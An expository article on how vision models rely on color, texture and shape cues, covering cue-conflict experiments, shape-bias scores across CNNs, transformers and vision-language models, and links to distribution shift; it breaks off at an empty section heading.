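# Color, texture and shape as cues in vision models, and whether cue reliance predicts failure under distribution shift

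## Cues, vision models and distribution shift

In computer vision, a cue is a property of an image, such as color, texture or shape, from which a model can infer what the image shows. Most photographs contain several cues at once. A ripe banana is yellow and curved, for example, and a model can learn to recognize it by either property. Training corrects wrong labels but does not specify which cue the model should use, so two models with identical scores may rely on different cues. The difference becomes apparent only when one of those cues changes or disappears, as color does in an unripe banana or a black-and-white print.

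### Training, testing and ImageNet

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a label from a fixed list. Developers train it on images that people have labeled, using an optimization procedure that adjusts its weights many thousands of times to reduce a numerical measure of the gap between its answers and those labels. They then test it on images it has not seen, which usually come from a random split of the same collection, so the training and test images follow the same distribution. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorize its training images, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will do well on images from other sources.

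The best-known collection is ImageNet, a database of 14 million web photographs in 21,841 categories. "Trained on ImageNet" normally means trained on a much smaller part of it, the data for the 2012 edition of a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, gave each one a single label and withheld the labels of the test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The selection of categories is lopsided, with 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

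### The main types of model

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a pattern in the few pixels it covers. Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas. The design builds in the assumptions that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in the image.

A vision transformer relies far less on such assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Self-attention then relates every patch to every other, and the model has to learn almost everything about how the patches fit together in space from data.

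Vision-language models take in both images and text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides modern ones into a visual encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model, and a link that lets the language model use those numbers to answer a written question. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an earlier and simpler model, CLIP, to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the categories and needs no labeled examples of them.

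### Color, texture and two sorts of shape

A cue is a property of the data, so a photograph has color cues whether or not a model uses them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) defines cues this way. The definitions of individual cues below follow *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025). Color is the chromatic information in an image, apart from any pattern or layout. Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur or basket weave, that stays recognizable in a small patch.

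An object's global shape is its overall outline and the arrangement of its parts, and its local shape is the contours of the parts themselves. Cutting a photograph of a cat into nine squares and shuffling them destroys the global shape, but an ear that lies within one square keeps its pointed contour, and the fur keeps its texture. If the squares are small enough, the ear's contour is lost too, but the fur's texture remains.

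Color, texture and shape overlap as cues. A leopard's spots form a texture, but each spot also has a shape and a color, so changing one cue in an experiment often alters another.

### Bananas and plums

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell bananas from plums, using photographs in which all the bananas are yellow and curved and all the plums are purple and round. A rule that uses only color or only shape would classify every photograph correctly. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a diagonal dataset because, in a grid with colors along one side and shapes along the other, every image falls on the diagonal.

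One model has learned only the color rule, another only the shape rule, and both are shown fruit that the developer never photographed.

| Picture | Color-user | Shape-user |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana or purple plum | Correct | Correct |
| Green banana | Unsettled, probably "banana" | "Banana", correct |
| Gray photograph of either fruit | No better than a guess | Correct |
| Yellow plum | "Banana", wrong | "Plum", correct |

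For a model that relies on color, "banana" is the likelier answer for the green banana, because green is closer in hue to yellow than to purple. But the training images don't determine the answer, and another model that relies on color might answer differently. The gray photograph has no hue, but in practice a purple plum also comes out darker than a yellow banana, so a model that had learned brightness along with hue might still do rather well. Only the yellow plum firmly leads a model that relies on color to the wrong answer, because the model has learned to associate yellow with bananas.

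An ordinary test set cannot distinguish the two models. If the developer holds back a random tenth of the photographs for testing, that tenth also contains only yellow bananas and purple plums. The color rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every photograph, so any score computed from the answers is the same for both models, even with a larger test set of the same kind.

Images that break the usual pairing of color and shape, such as purple bananas and yellow plums, help show which cue a model uses. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend labeling such images twice, once by each cue, and scoring the model against both sets of labels. With equal numbers of yellow bananas, yellow plums, purple bananas and purple plums, a model that uses only color scores 100% against the color labels and 50%, which is chance, against the shape labels. These scores are reversed for a model that uses only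 shape.

### Two ways for data to shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can change how a cue looks or what it indicates.

Nightfall changes how objects look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime images that then has to work at night, when brightness and contrast differ. Blur similarly changes how texture looks. Both shifts make the visual evidence unfamiliar or faint without changing which objects have which properties.

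A change in backgrounds can make a cue less reliable without changing how the cue looks. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass is a good sign of a cow. Grass predicts the label less well when the test images include cows on beaches or empty meadows, even though it looks the same as it did in training.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, express the division in terms of probability. For the fruit, the chance of meeting a given color together with a given label splits into two factors:

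$$p(\text{color}, \text{label}) = p(\text{color}) \times p(\text{label} \mid \text{color})$$

Either factor can change without the other. Green bananas change the first, because green had probability zero in training, while yellow plums change the second, because a yellow fruit is no longer certain to be a banana.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures much the same division with two numbers, each from 0 to 1. Diversity shift measures how common the features are that occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift measures how much the label probabilities associated with shared features differ between the datasets. If color is the feature and a market sells half green bananas and half purple plums, the diversity shift from the training set is 0.5 and the correlation shift is 0. If all the bananas are purple and all the plums yellow instead, diversity shift is 0 and correlation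 shift is 1. On real datasets the features are not known in advance, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and analyzed the features it extracted. They found that most of the established benchmarks contain mainly one kind of shift.

Moving a model to a new hospital can bring either kind of shift, so someone has to check which one occurred. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. The token was useful evidence only at the hospitals where the network was trained, so the network failed because what the cue indicated had changed.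 Camelyon17, a widely used benchmark of tumor images with training images from three hospitals and test images from another, showed mostly diversity shift when Ye and colleagues measured it. Its slides look different from one hospital to another because hospitals stain and prepare tissue differently.

Distribution shifts often occur together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models on data with controlled combinations of shifts. For example, they could tie an object's shape to its color in training while also leaving out some background colors. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it tended to account for most of the drop.

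A cue can also mislead more often when familiar groups appear in new proportions, even if no new kind of image appears. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, very few of the men are blond, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that models trained to recognize blond hair typically learn to use gender as a cue. If blond men are more common in deployment, errors rise with the share of people for whom the cue is wrong. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, separates tests on new sources from tests on familiar groups in new proportions.

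### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but fails under some shift. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues are enough to solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Each also works on similar test images. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

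The network in that experiment was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the same shortcut. The choice of architecture can therefore rule out a particular shortcut, but it does not necessarily make a network use the right cue among those that remain. In the banana and plum photographs, either type of network could use color or shape.

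Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the shift. A model that relies on color makes no mistakes in a shop that sells only yellow bananas and purple plums. If the shop's owner wanted the fruit sorted by color, shape would be the shortcut, and a model that relies on shape would misclassify a yellow plum. The intended cue can't be determined from the photographs, so a person has to name it. It is the cue whose answer the designer would endorse when the cues disagree.

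### Which cue, and does it matter?

For real models, it is much harder than in the fruit example to tell which cue a model uses and whether that cue predicts its errors on new data.

For the fruit, the forecast is simple arithmetic. Suppose half of a grocer's stock is plums, one plum in five is yellow, and everything else looks as it did in training. Color then points to the wrong answer for 10% of the fruit, and the color-user will be wrong on 10% while the shape-user makes no errors. Nobody has to run either model on the grocer's stock to know this. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, forecast the errors of vision-language models on a similar principle, for cues such as the surrounding scene and text in the image. Real models seldom follow one cue exclusively, though, and "the cue a model uses" can then mean at least three things:

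- Cue preference is which cue a model follows when two cues point to different answers, as color and shape do in the yellow plum.
- Cue reliance is how much worse a model does when a cue is removed, as in the gray photograph, or made to mislead, as when yellow plums replace purple ones.
- Cue sensitivity is how well a model recognizes objects from one cue shown alone, such as the black silhouette of a banana or a plain square of yellow.

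Most studies of cue preference compare shape with texture and report a score called shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines this score as the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

The three measurements agree for a model that uses only color or only shape, which may be why they are easy to confuse. They disagree for a third model that has learned both rules and follows color whenever the two conflict. This model calls a yellow plum a banana, so its preference is for color. It uses shape to classify a gray photograph correctly, so its reliance on color is zero when measured by removing color, but as high as possible when measured by making color misleading. It also recognizes silhouettes perfectly.

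Burgert and colleagues also argue that when cues conflict, a real network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network depends heavily on another. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites evidence that a network's intermediate layers can retain shape information even when it does not determine the output, so a texture answer does not show that the network failed to register shape.

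A forecast of how a model will perform depends on how its cue reliance was measured. The third model's preference for color predicts failure on gray security-camera footage of ordinary bananas and plums, but the model will sort them without mistakes. It will misclassify every plum in a crate of yellow ones, even though a test with gray photographs predicts success.

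## Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

Measuring cue preference requires images in which two cues indicate different objects. Photographs seldom contain such a conflict, because a cat's shape nearly always appears with cat fur, so researchers have to make the images themselves. Before they made them, most people in the field believed that networks recognized objects by shape, much as humans do, according to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). Two groups tested that belief in 2018 by putting the surface of one object on the shape of another.

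### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran the better-known test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories of animals, vehicles and other manufactured objects. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were typically patches of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for those they often used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly, since a network might otherwise ignore a texture simply because it didn't recognize it.

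They then combined the two kinds of image by style transfer, using an algorithm that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had published in 2016. The algorithm runs both source images through a trained network. From the photograph of, say, a cat, it records how strongly each filter responds at each position, which preserves the layout. From a picture of elephant skin it computes a Gram matrix,

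$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

where $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. The sum over positions retains which patterns occur together and discards where they occur, which is roughly what distinguishes a texture from a layout. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses resemble the cat's and its Gram matrix resembles that of the elephant skin. The result is a cat with gray, wrinkled skin, and the wrinkles also spread over the background.

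Pairing 160 shapes with 48 textures gives 7,680 possible images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category. Their analysis excludes the 80 images in which both categories are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

Ten people each looked at all 1,280 images in a 47-minute session. On each trial they saw a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise pattern was meant to limit feedback processing in the visual system, since the networks process an image in a single forward pass. The instructions were to click on whatever category they saw, with no right or wrong answer, and did not mention shape or texture. The networks received the same images, and Geirhos and colleagues mapped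 the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories to the 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

For the cat with elephant skin, the answer "cat" adds one to $n_{\text{shape}}$, "elephant" adds one to $n_{\text{texture}}$, and "truck" adds to neither. A score of 1 means that every counted answer matched the shape.

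| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People (average of ten) | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks are CNNs trained on ImageNet, and they followed texture more often than shape, although AlexNet did so by a fairly small margin. ResNet-50 assigned the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the elephant-skinned cat. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias toward texture in a network trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, and in networks that were unusually deep, wide or compact.

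People consistently favor shape. Individual observers had a shape bias between 92% and 99%, and Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report an average of 88% for children aged four to six. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the textures, the results hardly changed. Ten more were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but they still had a shape bias of about 70%. This suggests that people have only partial control over which cue they follow, at least when they see an image this briefly.

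### Texture confined to the object

The other 2018 experiment is simpler. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, with the surface of something else. The images included a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, an airplane with otter fur and a camel with zebra stripes. The texture stopped at the outline, and the background was blank. They showed these images to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

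For most of the 40 images, the network's first choice out of 1,000 categories matched neither the shape nor the texture. It matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. For the furry airplane, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the network assigned to the two matching categories. The texture category had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape category for 17. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. Pilot studies confirmed that people readily name all 40 images by shape.

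The same group's later article, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, says that the networks classified such images by texture, but the counts are less clear-cut. Applying the shape bias formula to the nine matching first choices would give VGG-19 a score of 56%, while comparing probabilities gives 43%. Both figures are far above the 17% that VGG-16 scored on the style-transfer images, but with so few images, neither is precise.

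Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the test images. Geirhos and colleagues made their own filled silhouettes as a control, and their CNNs showed a weaker texture preference on these than on the style-transfer images. Style transfer covers the whole image in texture, including the background, but keeps contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and the edges of its legs. A filled silhouette loses those inner contours, but it has a sharp outline and less textured area.

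The two designs therefore test somewhat different things. Baker's tests whether an outline can override the surface inside it, and it is the better check on outlines because it separates the two cleanly. But cut-out shapes on white look unlike the photographs in the training set, so a network may answer wrongly because the whole image is unfamiliar. Style transfer produces images with more natural statistics and yields enough answers matching either cue to calculate a meaningful ratio, but it separates shape from texture less cleanly. In both designs, a network's score depends partly on how much of each cue the images contain, so shape bias is best used to compare observers who saw the same images.

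### Scores of later models

Researchers have tested each new generation of models on the style-transfer images, and in March 2026 *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* still described the test as the standard one, while finding many of its images hard to recognize. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models and found that none matched people's shape bias. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, a difference that *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also reports. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images slightly altered to make it fail, also raised shape bias, and stronger alterations raised it further.

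*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the next large rise in shape bias, to 87%. This was a record for a vision model at the time, when most models scored between 20% and 30%. Its developers trained the model on about four billion images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. A much smaller transformer trained on the full ImageNet database scores 42%. The larger model also had far more data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

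The evidence on language supervision is more mixed. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a marked shape bias in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, even when its image encoder is a CNN. The bias weakened after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet but not after fine-tuning with CLIP's matching objective. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP training raised the shape-bias scores of both a modern CNN and a transformer, but to no more than 46.4%.

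Figures in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) fit this account less well. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 21%, no higher than the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels in 2018. CLIP models with convolutional encoders scored at most 37%, while those with transformer encoders scored between 47% and 59%. Judging by these figures, training on captions alone does little to raise a small CNN's score, and the choice of encoder matters a good deal.

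CLIP's score also depends on the phrases used for the categories, such as "a photo of a cat". In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) measured a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one phrase per category and 57% with 80 phrases combined. A difference of a few points between two CLIP models therefore means little unless the researchers used the same phrases for both.

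The same paper contains the highest scores of any model, which came from systems built to generate pictures from text. To classify an image $x$ with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to it and had the model restore it once for each category, with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then "... a dog", and so on. The answer is the category whose restored image comes closest to the original:

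$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y)\rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here, $x_t$ is the image after noise of strength $t$ is added, $\tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y)$ is the restored version for category $y$, $w_t$ is the weight for that noise level, and the average is over many noise samples. With this method, Imagen scored 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, which generates a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, scored 92%.

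Noise is one likely reason for the diffusion models' scores, because it obscures fine texture before outlines. When Jaini and colleagues applied the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50 during both training and testing, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images fell from 56% to 43%. Imagen also worked with images only 64 pixels wide, which lack much fine texture. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion worked at 512 pixels.

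By 2025 an ordinary CNN could reach a similar score. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that imitated the development of human vision from birth to age 25. The images were blurred, low in contrast and weak in color at first, then gradually became clearer. With about 1.5 million training images, the version tuned for shape scored 90%, compared with 34% for the same network trained on sharp images throughout and 81% for Geirhos and colleagues' earlier training on stylized images. A more moderate version scored 70% and was slightly more accurate than the baseline, at 65% against 63%. Contrast had the largest effect, with a score of 73% when only contrast was changed and 41% when only blur was changed.

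Results from 2026 suggest that the default preference for texture has not changed much. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) tested image encoders on new conflict images made from a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard encoders still mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026) again found that generative models favor shape more than traditional CNNs do.

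### Moving the preference with a prompt

Users can ask a vision-language model in words to attend to one cue. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024; conference version 2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested 23 such models on the style-transfer images. In one task, the models chose which of 16 lettered options best described the picture. In the other, they wrote a short description, which the researchers matched to the nearest category.

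| Model (2023–24) | Shape bias, multiple choice | Shape bias, description |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 53.6% |

Most of the models followed shape more often than texture, but all followed it much less often than people do. GPT-4V was an outlier with a low score. It declined to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions, but the ratio excludes refusals, so they don't directly explain the score. Language model size made no consistent difference.

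A comparison by Gavrikov and colleagues suggests that combining vision with language has a small average effect on shape bias, although they argue that it changes how a model uses visual cues. For 11 models, they could test the image encoder separately by matching its output to category names, as CLIP does. Five of the full models had a higher shape bias than their encoder, by up to 7.4 points, and six had a lower one, by up to 9.5 points. Only four of these differences were statistically significant. These models mostly score higher than a ResNet-50 because their encoders already do.

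Prompts had a clearer effect. Gavrikov and colleagues told the models to identify either the primary shape or the primary texture. They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, with feedback on how far each one shifted the score. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the score ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the share of answers that matched one of the two cues changed little. The model scored 68% with a neutral question, so prompts shifted it by up to about 19 points toward texture but only about 4 toward shape. The prompt search used the same images as the measurement, so the range may be narrower on new ones. People shifted somewhat more toward texture, from 96% to about 70%, when told to ignore shape.

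The answer can change with the question, so the encoder must pass on information about both cues. But the answers show little sign of both. In three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two options in only 17.7% of cases.

Lu and colleagues tested newer chat models on a related conflict, using scenes whose parts together form a large, simple shape. They scored whether a model named the shape or the scene. Although the prompt asked for the shape, ChatGPT-4o named it in 15% of the images, Llama 4 Scout in 12% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%. These percentages are not shape bias scores, because the competing cue is a whole scene rather than a texture. The results date from 2025, and chat models have improved a great deal since then.

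### Cases that strain the concept

An answer in a cue-conflict test shows a preference for shape or texture only if it fits one cue and clearly does not fit the other. For a horse painted with zebra stripes, the test would count "zebra" as a texture answer, but a model that relied mainly on shape could give the same answer, because a zebra has nearly the same shape as a horse. The zebra-striped camel that Baker and colleagues used is a better test, because no zebra has a hump. The 16 standard categories have a milder form of the same problem. For example, a dog with bear fur is a weaker test than an airplane with bear fur, because a dog is shaped more like a bear.

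Baker and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their results, that a network may learn to give texture less weight for manufactured objects, whose surfaces vary, than for an animal such as a leopard, whose fur is much the same from one individual to the next. A network that calls a leopard-print sofa a sofa may have learned only that upholstery is uninformative, since a sofa can have any pattern, and it could still follow texture when it has to tell one animal from another. Preference would then vary by category within a single model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* did find large differences between categories, which an average over 16 categories hides.

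Eleven of those 16 categories are manufactured objects, and "texture" is a doubtful word for them. If the texture source is a crowd of bottles, each bottle still has the shape of a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that many bottles side by side look like a surface even though one bottle does not. A network that classifies a cat covered in bottles as "bottle" may still be using shape, but on a smaller scale. In that case, the result shows a preference for small repeated forms over one large form, which is a narrower finding than a preference for surface over shape.

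Texture defines some categories. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* gives honeycomb, dishrag and brain coral as examples, and contrasts them with clocks and hourglasses, which people recognize mainly by shape. Honeycomb has no standard outline, so a conflict image can use its texture but hardly its shape. A piece of honeycomb cut into the form of an hourglass is still honeycomb, and a model that relied on shape to call it an hourglass would be wrong. The human score of 96% comes from 16 everyday categories, most of which have a characteristic outline, so it would be a poor target for a model that has to identify corals or fabrics.

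### Ordinary images, where the cues agree

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape and texture both indicate a cat, and a preference score such as shape bias does not measure how much each contributes to the answer. Suppose a network adds up its evidence with weight $w$ on shape and $1-w$ on texture, and both cues are equally clear. When they conflict, the cue with the larger weight decides the answer. A network with $w = 0.49$ would follow texture every time and have a shape bias of 0, and one with $w = 0.51$ would have a shape bias of 1. On ordinary photographs the two would behave almost identically, because each takes about half its evidence from each cue. Real networks get intermediate scores, partly because the cues are clearer in some images than in others, but these scores still do not measure how much each cue contributes on ordinary photographs.

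A cue-conflict score does not measure whether an observer can also recognize the losing cue. People follow shape in 96% of conflicts, yet they recognized almost all of the texture images when Geirhos and colleagues showed them those images alone. Likewise, a texture answer does not show that a network missed the shape, a difficulty that Baker and colleagues call the latency problem.

A model's shape bias can rise because the model gets better at using shape or merely because it gets worse at using texture, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other, so that only the arrangement distinguishes the two. Success on this test correlated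 with shape bias at 0.64, so differences in shape bias account for only about 41% of the variation in how well the models recognized global shape.

The shape-bias formula also drops every answer that matches neither cue. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* found that a vision transformer had a more human-like shape bias than a ResNet, but the ResNet was closer to people when the comparison covered the full distribution of errors.

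## What happens when a cue is removed or shown alone

To measure how much a network relies on a cue in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree, researchers weaken that cue and compare accuracy before and after:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue weakened}}{\text{accuracy on the original photographs}}$$

The lower the retained accuracy, the more the network relied on the cue. To measure cue sensitivity, they show the network one cue alone.

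People's preference for a cue can differ greatly from their reliance on it. In the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people followed shape 96% of the time. But when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine squares and shuffled them, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. They hardly needed the overall outline because the parts and surfaces of the objects were still there.

Sensitivity can part from preference too, and the shape-bias formula hides it. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Pum Jun Kim and colleagues compare a network that gives the shape answer for 8% of conflict images and the texture answer for 2% with another that gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have the same shape bias:

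$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The weaker network matches neither cue in 90% of the images. Shape bias can also rise when a network recognizes both cues less often. If a network's shape answers fall from 40% to 30% while its texture answers fall from 40% to 10%, its shape bias rises from 50% to 75%.

### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues also doubt the images themselves, and make three objections to the original experiment.

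Style transfer carries over colors and fragments of contour along with texture, so a conflict image of a boat filled with chair texture also contains bits of chair. Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they compared networks' results category by category. Accuracy on the texture half of the conflict images correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain no texture. Accuracy on the shape half correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images probably consists more of inner contours than of the overall outline.

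Burgert's group also objects that style transfer leaves texture in the background. A CNN pools evidence from every position in the image, so the whole image supports the texture category, while only the object's region supports the shape category.

Doshi and colleagues removed the texture outside the object and left the object as it was. Shape-bias scores rose consistently and substantially across 86 networks, although the networks themselves were unchanged. Training on stylized pictures is a method designed to make networks use shape. Removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as that training raises scores on the standard images. Masking the background also gives the object a crisper outline, so the rise may come partly from stronger shape cues and partly from weaker texture cues.

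The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so a person who was unsure might have picked the one that resembled the outline on the screen. Burgert's group used written category names, but its study contained no conflict images, so it can't show how much the icons mattered. Some of the human preference for shape may instead reflect how hard the textures are to make out, and there is better evidence for this explanation. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in each conflict image, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

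### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore dropped conflicts altogether. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories from ImageNet's validation set, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- To break up global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide.
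- To break up local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors but gives more weight to neighbors of a similar color. Fur blurs into a smooth patch, while the edge between a dark cat and a pale wall stays fairly sharp.
- To remove color, they converted the photograph to grayscale.

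Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognize a shuffled image from having seen the original. The timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose one of 16 written names or "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%.

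| Retained accuracy | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture weakened | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP with a transformer encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

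The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy under the finer shuffle, falling to about 28%. Shuffling leaves fur intact, so a network that recognized cats by fur alone should do almost as well as before. The ResNet-50 must therefore have been using something that the finer shuffle destroys.

The network can't be relying mainly on the overall outline, because the coarser shuffle destroys the outline too and the network kept 83% of its accuracy. The two grids differ in how well they preserve medium-sized structures, such as an ear or a wheel, which often fit inside a 75-pixel square but not a 37-pixel one. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. They suggest that the reliance on texture reported in the earlier experiment may have been reliance on local shape, since the texture images preserved pieces of contour.

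The argument holds against fine texture, but a coarse pattern is harder to rule out. The large patches on a giraffe's coat may repeat over more than 37 pixels, so a fine shuffle would break up that pattern as well as the shape of an ear. Whether the lost structure counts as "local shape" therefore depends partly on how coarse a pattern can be and still count as texture.

A check on all 1,000 ImageNet categories gave much the same ranking. The fine shuffle reduced performance more than the texture filter in 88% of them. Local shape mattered unusually little for corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, among others, as one would expect if the method is valid. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues together, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only color.

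Both ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so convolution alone does not cause the heavy dependence on local shape. The modern training recipe runs longer and alters the training images much more. But some of those alterations resemble the test. One pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and a second blanks out rectangles, so the retrained network had already trained on broken-up objects. Burgert's group acknowledges this overlap. The network may have learned to use more cues, or it may only have adapted to images with pieces in the wrong place.

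Modern training doesn't guarantee robustness to shuffling either. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two families of compact CNNs, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy under the finer shuffle. A vision transformer trained on labeled images kept 64%, about the same as the retrained ResNet-50, which counts against the idea that transformers inherently use shape more than CNNs do. CLIP's results were the closest to people's in every column.

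The 50% threshold makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are, because shuffling lowers a network's confidence even when its top category is still right. Counting the top category as the answer raises the standard ResNet-50's figure from 28% to 36% for the finer shuffle and from 80% to 84% for weakened texture, but doesn't change the ranking.

### Medical images and aerial photographs

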